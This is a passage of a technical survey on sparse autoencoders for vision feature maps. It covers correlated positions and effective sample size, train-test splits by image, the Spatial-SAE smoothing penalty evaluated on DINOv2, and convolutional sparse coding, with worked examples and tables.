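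The theorem also requires dependence to vanish with distance. Young allows a hidden variable that affects the whole image, such as where field boundaries fall relative to the pixels, but only if it leaves the distribution at each individual pixel unchanged. Knowing that a photograph shows a beach changes the distribution of vectors at every position, so a collection of photographs does not meet this condition.

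Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024) study squared error in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, which makes their results closer to the SAE case. Proofs that use blocks of length k often divide the sample size by k. They point out that this is the worst case, in which every observation appears k times. For many classes of functions, they show that once there is enough data, the main term in the error depends on the variance of the relevant sums, and slow decay of dependence affects only smaller terms. If observations in a block are nearly independent in practice, the bound reflects this.

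However, their results concern sequences and predicting a target from an input. They also require a class of functions that either is convex or has a best member equal to the true average of the target given the input. SAEs meet neither condition. The class is not convex, because the average of two SAEs with different dictionaries generally needs more atoms than either one. The second condition would require perfect reconstruction, because an SAE's target is its own input. Ziemann and colleagues note that a modified estimator can avoid these conditions, but SAE training does not use it.

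### Gradient noise

Correlation does not change the expected loss of a fixed dictionary, but it can make each training step noisier. If we hold the code fixed, the gradient of the squared error at one position with respect to atom k is

−2 z_k (x − x̂),

where z_k is the atom's coefficient. Two positions give similar gradients only if the atom is active at both and the reconstruction errors point in similar directions. Suppose the errors average zero and are independent of the coefficients. The correlation between the gradients at positions p and q is then the correlation between the errors, multiplied by E[z_p z_q]/E[z_p²]. If these two factors are 0.2 and 0.5, the gradients have a correlation of only 0.1. The gradients could therefore be much less correlated than the channel vectors.

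Shuffling removes most of the remaining effect within a batch. If the gradients have ρ = 0.1 in the table made from all 784 positions of 16,300 photographs, a batch of 4,096 consecutive rows is equivalent to about 52 independent samples. In a shuffled batch, an average of only 0.25 other rows come from the same photograph as any given row, so the batch is equivalent to about 4,000 independent samples. But over many passes through the table, the SAE may still learn peculiarities of those 16,300 photographs.

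He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, trained an SAE on an 8×8 grid from the middle of an image generator. They take 64 images per step and use every position, which gives 4,096 vectors. They write that this can "substantially increase the number of effective training samples", but do not test it. Compared with one vector per image, the formula gives the following increases:

| Correlation between positions | Effective samples per step | Increase over one per image |
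|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,513 | 39 times |
| 0.1 | 561 | 8.8 times |
| 0.5 | 126 | 2.0 times |

Their statement is plausible if the correlation between positions is low, although the number of independent samples always grows by less than the number of vectors, which grows 64-fold. Their grid comes from the network's deepest layer, where each position can draw on a large part of the image, so the correlation may be high.

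An experiment in supervised learning suggests that this kind of noise may not matter much. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2016) trained a network to label every pixel and tested a loss that ignored a random share of the output positions. Each batch included proportionally more images to keep the expected number of positions the same. Sampling positions this way had no significant effect on how quickly the loss fell per step, but training took longer because the network had to process more images.

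The same work compared batch sizes using a fixed sequence of 100,000 images. Updating after every image gave an overlap score of 60.7%, against 51.9% when updating after every 20. Higher momentum, which has an effect similar to a larger batch, raised the single-image score to 63.6%. Highly correlated batches can evidently train a network well, at least if there are many of them. But every run used the same 8,498 images, so these experiments tested the effect of gradient noise, not the effect of having fewer images.

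### Common and rare atoms

The effective sample size of a feature map also differs between atoms. Suppose an atom occurs in a fraction q of photographs, and is active at a fraction f of the positions in each of them. The probability that it is active at a random position is qf, and the probability that it is active at two random positions in the same photograph is about qf². The correlation between the two is therefore

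ρ = f(1 − q) / (1 − qf),

which is close to f if the atom is rare. For estimating how often the atom fires, a complete map is then worth at most about 1/f samples. If the atom fills half of the map whenever it occurs, the map is worth about two samples. If it covers 1% of the map, the map is worth about 89.

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on vectors that each describe a 10-metre pixel of satellite imagery. They measured each feature's spatial range, the distance at which the correlation between its activations falls to 0.37. For one of the two models they studied, the median range was 20 to 33 km for SAE atoms, depending on the type of SAE, and 1,240 km for the original dimensions of the vectors. If the number of independent samples in an area is inversely proportional to the square of the range, the same area contains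 over a thousand times as many samples for the median atom as for the median dimension.

An SAE with random, untrained atoms and a trained encoder had a median distance of 23 km, so the shorter distances come from sparsity rather than from learning good atoms. Something similar may happen in convolutional feature maps, and the autocorrelation of the channel vectors would then understate how many independent samples the maps provide for most atoms.

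For a rare atom, the number of photographs that contain it matters most. If an atom occurs in one photograph in 1,000 and is active at 50 of the 784 positions there, both ways of collecting 12.8 million vectors would give about 816 vectors where it is active.

| | 10 positions from 1.28 million photographs | All 784 positions from 16,300 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors with the atom active | 816 | 816 |
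| Photographs they come from | about 620 | about 16 |
| Relative standard error of the firing rate | 4.4% | 25% |

Treating the vectors as independent would give a standard error of 3.5% in both cases. The small number of photographs could also change which atom the SAE learns. If the feature is a zebra's stripes and most of the 16 photographs show zebras on dry grass, the SAE could learn one atom for the stripes and the grass together. For a feature that occurs in one photograph in 100,000, the second design has an 85% chance of including no examples.

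### Splitting by image

Dependence also affects how to test an SAE. If rows from one photograph appear in both the training and test tables, the SAE is tested on vectors similar to those it was trained on, which can make its test error too low. In Young's simulations, a decision tree trained on a random half of an image's pixels and tested on the other half appeared up to 2.8 percentage points more accurate than it was on new images. According to Young, a linear classifier would have almost no such bias here, because it cannot memorise local noise. An SAE with many atoms, trained on few photographs, could have a bias closer to the decision tree's.

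Young also trained the tree on the left half of an image and tested it at increasing distances from the boundary. The bias was 1.2 percentage points at seven pixels and disappeared at about the correlation range of 50 pixels. In a photograph, correlation may extend across the whole frame, so a gap between training and test positions may not be enough. It is safer to assign whole photographs to either training or testing, as Sharma did.

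Splitting by photograph removes this bias but doesn't guarantee correct error bars. A thousand test photographs at mixed3b give 784,000 losses. If losses within each photograph have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, treating them as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(1 + 783 × 0.1), or 8.9. Averaging the loss within each photograph and calculating the standard error from the 1,000 averages corrects this without requiring an estimate of ρ.

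The photographs must also be independent. Benson and colleagues divided 210,000 satellite patches between training, validation and testing, and used only two pixels from each test patch to measure reconstruction. Even if those two pixels were identical, treating them as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of only 1.4. But the sample has about one patch per 640 square kilometres of land, so the patches are roughly 25 km apart. That is similar to the median correlation distance of their atoms, so some training and test patches are probably related. Frames from one video or near-duplicate photographs would cause the same problem. For the generated images that Cywiński and Deja used, all images from the same basic description should go in the same part of the split, along with all their denoising steps.

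### Varying positions at a fixed budget

No published experiment seems to have varied the number of vectors taken from each image while keeping the total number of SAE training vectors fixed. *TORINO* (2026), which uses SAE codes to reduce the number of image tokens in vision-language models, evaluates an SAE trained on two random patches per image and suggests that training on all patches of a large dataset would provide much more visual diversity. That change would increase both the total number of vectors and the number per image, so it would not separate their effects.

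The benefit of using more positions would depend on the feature. With ρ = 0.1, two positions from a photograph are equivalent to 1.8 independent samples, and using every position could raise this to at most 10. But if a feature is active at 50 of 784 positions, two random positions include an active one in only 12% of the photographs where the feature occurs, while ten do so in 48% and the complete map always does. Taking more positions from a fixed set of photographs can therefore add examples of a small, rare feature even if it barely reduces the average loss.

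A direct test on mixed3b could use 1.28 million vectors in three ways:

| Positions per photograph | Photographs | Effective samples if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,280,000 | 1,280,000 |
| 10 | 128,000 | 674,000 |
| 784 | 1,633 | 16,100 |

Each SAE should train for the same number of steps on shuffled vectors, with positions drawn uniformly. One could then compare the SAEs' reconstruction error on new photographs and check which atoms reappear when training uses different photographs. An SAE with eight atoms per channel has 3,840 atoms, so the third design would provide only about four effective samples per atom. If dependence between positions harms the dictionary, the damage should be easiest to see in that design.

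## Does coding each position separately damage the learned features?

Using more photographs can make up for correlated samples, but the loss still ignores which positions are neighbours. Some researchers use a Bayesian interpretation of the loss to argue that this builds a false assumption about images into the SAE and makes its features worse.

### The assumption in the loss

Suppose each channel vector is a sparse combination of atoms plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². Leaving out the offset, this is

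xᵢ = D zᵢ + noise,

where the columns of D are the atoms. By Bayes' rule, the most probable codes given the vectors are those that minimise

(1/2σ²) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − D zᵢ‖² − log p(z₁, …, zₙ).

Here p is the prior, the probability of the codes before anyone has seen the vectors. Apart from constant factors, this expression equals the SAE loss if

p(z₁, …, zₙ) ∝ Πᵢ exp(−(λ/2σ²) ‖zᵢ‖₁).

The penalty is a sum over samples, so the prior is a product with one factor per sample. The codes at different positions are therefore independent under this prior. If an atom is active at 5% of positions, the prior gives it a 5% chance of being active at any given position, even if it is active at all the surrounding ones. For an atom that detects grass, the true chance in the middle of a lawn might be 95%.

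Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) derived this result for language models in *Priors in Time*, where the samples are tokens (words or pieces of words), and extended it to SAEs without an L1 penalty. For TopK, the prior makes every set of k atoms equally likely at each token, regardless of which atoms are active at other tokens. BatchTopK is less straightforward because the samples in a batch share a fixed total number of active atoms. Lubana and colleagues replaced this total with a penalty for each active atom, and the prior then factorises across tokens too.

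The samples were far from independent in the language models studied, where up to 80% of the variance of a token's vector lay in the space spanned by the 500 vectors before it.

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, apply the argument to images. They express the loss's indifference to position as

L(PZ, D; PX) = L(Z, D; X),

where the rows of X are the vectors of one image, the rows of Z are their codes, and P is any reordering of the rows. A compact patch of grass therefore costs the same as the same vectors and codes scattered across the grid.

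The loss can still differ between a solid map and a broken one for the same photograph. The vectors keep their positions in this comparison, and if ten neighbouring vectors are nearly identical, the encoder will usually give them similar codes. That is how Collins and colleagues could get connected regions from a factorisation with no spatial term.

### The loss as an average

The same loss can be read as an average over positions, without assuming that they are independent. An average income is meaningful even if the survey includes several people from each household. Likewise, minimising the summed loss finds the dictionary that best reconstructs a typical channel vector.

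Statisticians sometimes ignore dependence on purpose. Varin, Reid and Firth, in *An Overview of Composite Likelihood Methods*, describe the independence likelihood, which multiplies the probabilities of single observations even when they are known to be dependent. If the model for a single observation is correct, the estimates still approach the true values as the number of independent groups grows, though they can be less precise than those of a model that includes the dependence. For feature maps, the groups would be photographs.

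The independence likelihood can only estimate parameters that describe one observation at a time. It can estimate a dictionary meant to describe single channel vectors, but the loss contains no information about which atoms tend to occur at neighboring positions.

The Bayesian reading is also open to objection, because a penalty need not be the negative logarithm of a prior. *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?* shows that, for any prior, the average of the possible codes, weighted by their probability given the data, also minimises a squared error plus some penalty, and that this penalty generally corresponds to a different prior. The proof covers the removal of Gaussian noise, and Gribonval and Machart extend it in *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?* to general linear problems, which include finding a code for a known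 dictionary.

So using an L1 penalty doesn't require assuming that the codes at each position follow the distribution exp(−‖z‖₁). But a per-position encoder may still ignore useful information. If codes at neighbouring positions are dependent, the best Bayesian estimate at one position will generally use the vectors around it, whichever of the two estimates we choose.

How much the neighbours could add depends on how much context each vector already contains. At mixed3b, a vector's receptive field already covers most of the pixels in its immediate neighbours' receptive fields. The neighbours could still help to choose between codes, because an SAE has more atoms than channels and several sparse codes may reconstruct the same vector about equally well. Suppose a grass atom reconstructs a vector with a squared error of 0.10 and a foliage atom with 0.09. The loss favours the foliage atom, even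 in the middle of a lawn. Small differences between vectors could then leave holes in the grass atom's activation map.

### Fragmented maps

Mencattini and colleagues call such features fragmented. Either a feature's map has holes inside the object it should cover, or one concept is split across several atoms, so that neighbouring positions in the same region activate different atoms.

Ignoring neighbours is only one possible cause. Lubana and colleagues prove that an SAE with low error must switch between atoms if the vectors vary in more independent ways than the code has active atoms. For example, if a texture varies in brightness, colour and scale, a code with two active atoms cannot represent all three changes, so slightly different patches of the texture will activate different pairs of atoms. A third active atom might solve this without information about neighbours. Another cause,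 according to Mencattini and colleagues, is that the dictionary with the lowest error at a fixed number of active atoms may contain atoms that mix several concepts.

A map may also fail to match an object because the network itself has spread the information across positions. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports atoms in vision models that are not localised, so the patches where they are most active may not show what they respond to. Filling the holes in such a map would make it look more like an object but would not make it describe the network more accurately.

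### Neighbour measurements in DINOv2

Mencattini and colleagues first tested whether neighbouring vectors depend on each other in DINOv2, an image transformer that divides a 224×224-pixel image into a 16×16 grid of patches and represents each patch by 768 numbers. They measured how much of a patch's vector its neighbours explain. To control for content shared across the whole image, they compared this with how much an equal number of randomly chosen patches from the same image explain.

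The true neighbours explained more. Nearby patches were also more similar than distant ones at every stage of the network. These vectors are therefore not independent, and coming from the same image is not the only reason.

Some of this effect may come from the patches' positions rather than their content. When Mencattini and colleagues averaged the vectors at each position over many images, a plot of the averages resembled the grid of positions, so nearby positions have similar average vectors. Comparing against random patches from the same image doesn't control for this, but pairing positions across different images would.

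### Spatial-SAE

These measurements don't show that ignoring neighbours harms the features. To test that, Mencattini and colleagues built Spatial-SAE, which splits the code at each position into two parts:

zᵢ = sᵢ + rᵢ.

The smooth part s is for content that continues across several positions, such as a wall. The local part r, which they call the innovation, is for content that does not, such as a thin pole in front of the wall. To the usual loss they add

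(μ/2) [ Σ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² + κ Σ ‖rᵢ‖² − Σ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖² ],

where the sums over i and j run over pairs of neighbours. The first term charges the smooth part for every difference between neighbours. The last term rewards the local part for such differences. Without the middle term, the SAE could lower its loss forever by making the local coefficients larger, and κ is the smallest constant that prevents this. In Bayesian terms, the penalty replaces the independent prior with a Markov random field, in which each position's code depends directly only on those of its neighbours.

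In the image experiments, each position has up to 12 neighbours, the positions at most two steps away when horizontal and vertical steps are added together. With these neighbours, κ is about 16.3 on a large grid. The table gives the value of the terms in brackets for one atom whose coefficient is 1 at some positions away from the borders and 0 elsewhere.

| Active positions | Cost in the smooth part | Cost in the local part |
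|---|---|---|
| A single position | 12 | 4 |
| A 5×5 block | 96 | 312 |
| A 5×5 block with a hole in the centre | 108 | 284 |
| A straight line of 25 | 206 | 202 |

A solid block has a much lower penalty in the smooth part than in the local part, and a hole in the block adds 12 to its smooth penalty. A single point has a lower penalty in the local part, and a line has a high penalty in both. The implementation also divides each part's penalty by the number of atoms in that part, which changes the balance between the two columns but not the comparisons within each column.

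The encoder also uses neighbours. It computes the smooth code from the 12 surrounding vectors, using attention to set the weight of each one, and excludes the vector at the position itself. A second encoder then computes the local code from whatever the smooth code did not reconstruct. The two codes use separate atoms.

For the TopK version, Mencattini and colleagues allow 16 active atoms per position, 14 smooth and 2 local. The encoder therefore selects 14 of the 16 without using the vector they are supposed to describe. An active smooth atom is a prediction from the surrounding positions, and the network may not represent the atom's feature at that position.

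Lubana and colleagues had already used a similar split for text. Their method predicts part of each token's vector from the preceding tokens and gives the remainder to an ordinary SAE. Its reconstructions explained 73% of the variance on short stories, against 72% for BatchTopK. But the predicted part can use any number of active atoms, and the method's attention includes the current token. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that their method still assumes the remainders are independent.

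*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a simpler method for text. It rewards one part of the dictionary for giving adjacent tokens similar codes and leaves the other part unconstrained. To stop the first part from producing the same code everywhere, it also penalises similarity between codes from different texts. Spatial-SAE has no such penalty and relies on reconstruction to keep its smooth code informative.

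### Tests with known atoms

Nobody knows the correct atoms in a real network, so Mencattini and colleagues also generated artificial feature maps from a known dictionary of 256 atoms. Each map was the sum of a smooth set of activations, made by blurring random noise and keeping the high values, and a local set, made from small spots with a chequered pattern. For each type of SAE, they compared Spatial-SAE with the ordinary version in 300 matched runs. One of these types, JumpReLU, learns a separate activation threshold for each atom. The table shows how often Spatial-SAE did better.

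| SAE type | Active in the right places (F1) | Match with true atoms | Less mixing of concepts | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85.0% | 85.7% | 87.7% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 100% | 98.7% | 96.0% | 100% |
| TopK and BatchTopK (each) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

These rates overstate the evidence for the spatial penalty because Spatial-SAE received the smooth and local activations separately, while the ordinary SAE received only their sum. That gave Spatial-SAE a large advantage, and no one has the correct separation for a real network.

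A further experiment with TopK, over 159 settings, tests the effect of the separated activations apart from that of the penalty. With the separated activations alone, the two-part model beat the ordinary SAE in 98% or 99% of settings on the first three measures. Adding a weak penalty improved the two-part model's match with true atoms in 96% of settings and its F1 in 91%. With a penalty ten times as strong, these rates fell to 64% and 79%. In one set of tests that varied the number of atoms and channels, the strong penalty made F1 worse in a third of the settings.

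A well-tuned penalty can therefore help, by up to 6.9 percentage points of F1 in these tests. The data also suited the penalty. Mencattini and colleagues avoided sampling from the exact prior it represents, but they still built the maps from smooth regions and small alternating spots, the two patterns it favours.

### Results on photographs

The experiments on DINOv2 are fairer, because both models start from the same vectors. Mencattini and colleagues used ADE20K, a set of images in which people have labelled every pixel with a class such as sky, wall or car. For each class, they found the atom whose active positions best matched the labelled region and calculated its F1 score, which falls with both missed and false positions. They then expressed this as a percentage of the score of a linear classifier trained on the labels, so 100 means that a single atom locates the class as well as the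 classifier does.

With TopK, this normalised F1 rose from 57.5 to 65.4. It also rose for the other three types, but reconstruction became much worse for all four.

| SAE type | Normalised F1, ordinary | Normalised F1, Spatial-SAE | Variance explained, ordinary | Variance explained, Spatial-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 57.5 | 65.4 | 70.4% | 52.4% |
| BatchTopK | 55.9 | 60.3 | 69.2% | 52.4% |
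| ReLU | 50.5 | 55.5 | 53.7% | 39.1% |
| JumpReLU | 52.1 | 56.7 | 52.2% | 41.4% |

Another measure, region coherence, compares codes at pairs of positions the same distance apart. It is the average similarity between codes in the same labelled region minus the average similarity between codes in different regions, multiplied by 100. For TopK, it rose from 15.5 to 25.9. The distances are matched because any blurring of the codes would otherwise tend to raise the score.

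The F1 score has two limitations. It uses only images that contain the class, so a grass atom's score doesn't drop if the atom also fires in photographs of green cars without grass. It also covers only the best atom for each of up to 150 classes, while the dictionary has 3,072 atoms.

Ratings by a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, partly fill the first gap. For each class's best atom, the model saw the seven images that most activated the atom, without knowing which SAE it came from. It rated from 1 to 10 how consistently the atom picked out one concept and how well the map covered that concept. Both ratings improved for all four types. Mencattini and colleagues also tested a second labelled collection, COCO-Stuff, using the settings they had chosen on ADE20K. The coverage rating rose by 0.34 to 0.74 points and the consistency rating by 0.14 to 0.73. Normalised F1 rose by 1.4 to 7.1 points,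 so the improvement doesn't depend on tuning to one dataset.

Agreement between several scores is useful because a single score can mislead. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared common interpretability measures for vision SAEs with a new one, in which a language model describes an atom and then tries to predict where it will be active. They checked the new measure in a user study. The common measures did not correlate with the new one or with each other. The researchers did not test normalised F1 or region coherence, but they recommend comparing against ground-truth labels, as normalised F1 does.

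### The cost in reconstruction

Mencattini and colleagues argue that reconstruction is the wrong goal, since atoms that mix concepts can reconstruct better than atoms that keep them apart. That is a good reason not to choose the SAE with the lowest error. But an SAE that leaves out nearly half the variance may also leave out features that the network uses.

The loss was largest for fine detail. The ordinary SAE's advantage in explained variance grew from 0.11 at low spatial frequencies (slow variations across the image) to 0.37 at high ones (rapid changes from one position to the next). Mencattini and colleagues see little harm in this, because the labelled regions vary mostly at low frequencies. The highest frequencies made up over four times as large a share of the variation in ordinary codes as in the labels. However, a label is constant inside its region by definition, so an atom for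 a texture or an object part will always vary more than the label does.

Their tests with different numbers of active atoms allow another comparison. At equal sparsity, Spatial-SAE had the higher F1 for every type and at every level from 8 to 256 active atoms. At roughly equal reconstruction, most of the advantage disappears:

| SAE type | Variance explained, ordinary and Spatial-SAE | Active atoms, ordinary and Spatial-SAE | Normalised F1, ordinary and Spatial-SAE |
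|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 61.1% and 61.1% | 8 and 64 | 58.0 and 61.0 |
| TopK | 70.4% and 69.1% | 16 and 256 | 57.5 and 57.3 |
| BatchTopK | 69.2% and 68.4% | 16 and 128 | 55.9 and 55.0 |
| ReLU | 66.1% and 66.1% | 32 and 128 | 49.1 and 44.8 |
| JumpReLU | 52.2% and 51.6% | 16 and 32 | 52.1 and 54.3 |

Spatial-SAE needs two to sixteen times as many active atoms to reach the same reconstruction quality, and at that matched quality its F1 is sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Mencattini and colleagues chose its settings for 16 active atoms, so better tuning might help at other levels. Still, on this evidence, someone who needs a faithful reconstruction has little reason to prefer it.

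Part of the gap could come from how the batches were built. The ordinary SAE trained on 4,096 shuffled vectors per step, while Spatial-SAE needed 16 whole grids, which contain the same number of vectors but give a smaller effective sample size.

### The penalty and the encoder

Spatial-SAE changes the loss, the code and the encoder at once, so Mencattini and colleagues varied them separately, using TopK with 16 active atoms. The table shows the mean or median change from each step across 14 pairs of models.

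| Change | Normalised F1 | Region coherence | Variance explained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the penalty to a two-part code | +6.5 | +2.5 | −5.5 |
| Replace a one-part code with a two-part code, with the penalty in place | +6.1 | −2.9 | −0.8 |
| Predict the smooth code from neighbours, using attention | +2.0 | +2.7 | −2.6 |
| Predict the smooth code from neighbours, using a convolution | −0.3 | +2.2 | −3.5 |

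The encoder in the first two rows computes each position's code from that position's vector alone. Most of the gain in F1 therefore comes from a training loss that compares neighbouring codes and a code with room for local detail, and doesn't require an encoder that takes neighbouring vectors as input. After training, such an SAE can still encode every position separately.

The two-part code matters less than its row in the table suggests. With a penalty ten times as strong, its average F1 advantage shrank to 0.2 points. An ordinary one-part code with that penalty reached an F1 of 66.0, slightly above the full Spatial-SAE's 65.4, but it explained only 41.9% of the variance, compared with 52.4% for the Spatial-SAE. The split thus mainly improves reconstruction, with a similar F1.

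Increasing the penalty by another factor of ten lowered the two-part model's F1 by 43 points and raised region coherence by 16. A nearly uniform code can evidently score well on coherence even when its atoms no longer match any class, so coherence alone is not a reliable basis for choosing the penalty strength.

### Edges, curves and convolutional networks

All these image experiments use DINOv2, where attention in each layer can bring information from the whole image into every patch's vector. Mencattini and colleagues took the vectors from the last layer and tested the features on classes that smooth maps suit well, such as sky, wall and car.

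Many of the known features at mixed3b are curves and edges, which occupy thin lines. For the same number of active positions, the smooth part of the penalty is about twice as large for a straight line as for a square block. A curve also changes direction, so an atom for one orientation may be active at only two or three positions before another atom replaces it. The penalty would discourage this switch and could push the SAE towards atoms that respond to curves of any orientation, which would undo the separation of curve orientations that Gorton found. The ADE20K labels could not be used to detect this damage, because they contain no classes for curves.

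The right amount of smoothing may also depend on the layer. Lubana and colleagues found that, in the language model Llama, their predicted component worked well halfway through the network, but the local component dominated about 81% of the way through. They suggest that ordinary SAEs may suit deeper layers. Convolutional networks could differ, since their receptive fields grow with depth.

No independent replication of Spatial-SAE seems to have appeared since October 2026. A first test on InceptionV1 could add only the smoothing penalty to an ordinary SAE, at several strengths and in both mixed3b and a later layer. It should include a control that replaces each position's neighbours with random positions from the same photograph. If random neighbours improved the atoms as much as real ones, the benefit would come from making codes more alike across the whole image, not from the spatial structure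 that the per-position loss ignores.

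## How does convolutional sparse coding represent a feature map?

In convolutional sparse coding, each atom is a small kernel that spans several positions, and the code gives the location and strength of each occurrence. Spatial-SAE instead keeps each atom at a single position and encourages neighbouring codes to be alike.

### Shifted copies

Suppose the motif 1, 2, 1 occurs once in a long row of zeros, and we look at the row through windows of length 3. Five different windows contain some of the motif: (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 1), (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). A dictionary that describes each window with a single atom needs five atoms. A convolutional dictionary stores 1, 2, 1 once and uses one coefficient to mark where it occurs.

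The difference is larger when motifs overlap. Two copies that start two places apart add up to 1, 2, 2, 2, 1. This sum contains three new windows, including (2, 2, 2), but the convolutional code needs only one more coefficient to represent it.

*Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) traces learning dictionaries from image patches to Olshausen and Field in 1996. Many of the atoms learned this way are shifted copies of one another, a criticism that *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* (Bristow and Lucey, 2014) credits to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues in 2010. Bristow and Lucey also write that the patch and convolutional methods behave equivalently if the patch method uses every patch. That cannot be true of the codes in the example, where using every window produces five codes instead of one coefficient.

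The convolutional method predates this criticism. According to Bristow and Lucey, Lewicki and Sejnowski (1999) found when and how strongly fixed kernels occur in a signal, and Grosse et al. (2007) also learned the kernels and extended the method to images. Current interest dates from 2010, when Kavukcuoglu et al. and Zeiler et al. used the method to learn image features. Zeiler's version, the deconvolutional network, learned several layers of features, and Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg (2017) credit it with inspiring the revival in *Convolutional Dictionary Learning*.

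### Neighbouring channel vectors

Suppose an image pattern produces the channel vectors a, b, a at three neighbouring positions of a feature map. A per-position SAE stores a and b as two atoms and uses three activations to code the pattern, one per position. Convolutional sparse coding can store the whole sequence in one kernel that spans three positions, so it needs only one activation.

The SAE's redundancy is in its codes, which use three coefficients where one would do, and its dictionary doesn't record that a and b occur together. Unlike a dictionary for pixel patches, the SAE's dictionary needs no shifted copies of its atoms. If the pattern moves by one position, the same three vectors appear one position further along, and the same two atoms still describe them. Wohlberg (2015) objects in *Efficient Algorithms for Convolutional Sparse Representations* that coding overlapping patches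 separately gives each pixel several conflicting values. Channel vectors don't overlap, so each number in a feature map gets only one reconstruction.

The network can still introduce shifted copies of a pattern. Neighbouring receptive fields overlap, so a and b may both describe the same piece of the image, off-centre in one and centred in the other. Aliasing also changes the vectors when the pattern shifts by less than a stride, and a kernel that moves only by whole positions cannot correct for this. So either kind of dictionary may need several versions of the pattern.

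The kernel reduces the number of coefficients only if the three vectors keep the same proportions. If the pattern sometimes produces a, 2b, a, or is partly hidden and produces only a, b, the kernel leaves an error that other atoms must correct. Atoms at single positions can represent these changes because their coefficients vary independently.

### The model and its objective

The model builds a feature map by placing kernels on the grid and adding them up. Let d_m[u] be the C numbers of kernel m at offset u, where u runs over an s×s square, and let z_m be the coefficient map of that kernel, with one number per position. The reconstruction at position p is

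X̂[p] = Σ_m Σ_u d_m[u] z_m[p − u],

or X̂ = Σ_m d_m * z_m for short, where * stands for convolution. Training looks for the kernels and coefficient maps that minimise

Σ_n [ ½‖X_n − Σ_m d_m * z_m,n‖² + λ Σ_m ‖z_m,n‖₁ ],

where n runs over photographs and each kernel has length 1, which closes the same loophole as in an L1 autoencoder.

Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg describe a version of convolutional sparse coding for images with several channels, in which all channels share the coefficient maps. They fix the length of each channel of each kernel separately. This would be a poor choice at mixed3b because it would give every atom equal weight in all 480 channels. Fixing the length of the whole kernel instead allows an atom to have weight in only a few channels.

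If s is 1, the only offset is zero, and the reconstruction becomes X̂[p] = Σ_m d_m z_m[p]. No term of the objective then involves two positions, and it splits into a separate problem for each channel vector:

½‖x_p − D z_p‖² + λ‖z_p‖₁.

This is per-position sparse coding. Apart from its offset and its nonnegative coefficients, an L1 autoencoder solves the same problem approximately.

If s is 3, each coefficient affects nine positions. Kernels placed up to two positions apart overlap, so the best value of a coefficient depends on the other coefficients in the surrounding 5×5 block. The dictionary also has more weights. At mixed3b, each 3×3 kernel has 4,320 weights, so a dictionary of 3,840 kernels has 16.6 million, compared with 1.8 million for the same number of single-position atoms.

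The L1 penalty is a sum of the coefficients' absolute values, so in the Bayesian interpretation, the prior still treats the codes at different positions as independent. The dependence between channel vectors comes from the kernels, which spread each coefficient over several positions.

As a result, convolutional sparse coding favours scattered coefficients, while the smooth part of Spatial-SAE favours solid blocks of active positions. On a lawn, for example, a 3×3 grass kernel can cover the grass with one coefficient at every third position in each direction, and the penalty discourages filling the gaps. The coefficient map z_m then looks like a grid of isolated points even though the grass is continuous. Plotting the size of d_m * z_m at each position, instead of z_m, shows where the atom contributes.

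### Shifting the input

The atoms are shift-invariant, because the model uses the same kernels everywhere. The coefficient maps are not, because they record where the kernels occur. If T_d shifts a map by d positions, then

T_d (Σ_m d_m * z_m) = Σ_m d_m * (T_d z_m),

so shifting the coefficient maps shifts the reconstruction by the same amount. On a grid that wraps around at its edges, a shift also leaves the error and the penalty unchanged, so the best code for the shifted feature map is the shifted code. A description that ignores position needs a further step, such as summing each coefficient map.

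On a grid with borders, the codes can change in other ways. In *Variations on the CSC model*, Rey-Otero, Sulam and Elad (2018) coded two crops of one photograph, shifted vertically by four pixels. After they realigned the two codes, the amount of activity at each position still differed between them across the image, most noticeably in smooth regions. This can happen because kernels overlap. On the lawn, any of three rows could hold the first line of grass kernels. The border helps determine which one, and each line then constrains the next. A per-position SAE with a fixed threshold does not have this problem.

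### Finding the codes

With the kernels fixed, the objective is convex, and a simple method called iterative shrinkage can minimise it. It starts with all coefficients at zero and repeats four steps:

1. Subtract the current reconstruction from the feature map, which leaves a residual R.
2. For every kernel and position, compute the inner product of the kernel with the residual beneath it, g_m[p] = Σ_u d_m[u] · R[p + u].
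3. Add g_m[p] / L to each coefficient, where 1/L is the step size.
4. Move each coefficient towards zero by λ/L, and set it to zero if it would cross. This is soft thresholding.

The method converges if L is large enough. For the motif 1, 2, 1, the unit-norm kernel is (1, 2, 1)/√6, and L = 8/3 works. With λ = 0.2, the first pass produces five positive coefficients because five shifts of the kernel overlap the motif: 0.08, 0.54, 0.84, 0.54 and 0.08. Later passes remove the outer four because the central kernel already accounts for the motif. At the minimum, only the central coefficient remains, with a value of 2.25.

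Mairal and colleagues show that if the atoms are mutually perpendicular, a single soft thresholding gives the exact answer. Overlapping copies of a kernel are usually not perpendicular, so one pass is not enough here. If coefficients cannot be negative, that first pass is a convolution followed by a bias and a ReLU, much like an SAE encoder whose input covers several positions. Such an encoder would have to learn weights that suppress the four extra responses, since it has no later passes to remove them.

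### Learning the kernels

To learn the kernels, most methods alternate between two updates. They first improve the codes with the kernels fixed. They then adjust the kernels to reduce the squared error with the codes fixed, and rescale each one to length 1. The gradient step for kernel m moves d_m[u] in the direction

Σ_p z_m[p] R[p + u],

which is the average residual around the places where the kernel occurs, weighted by its strength there. If the feature map contains a, b, a and the kernel so far holds only a, b, the residual at the third position is a, and this step adds it to the kernel.

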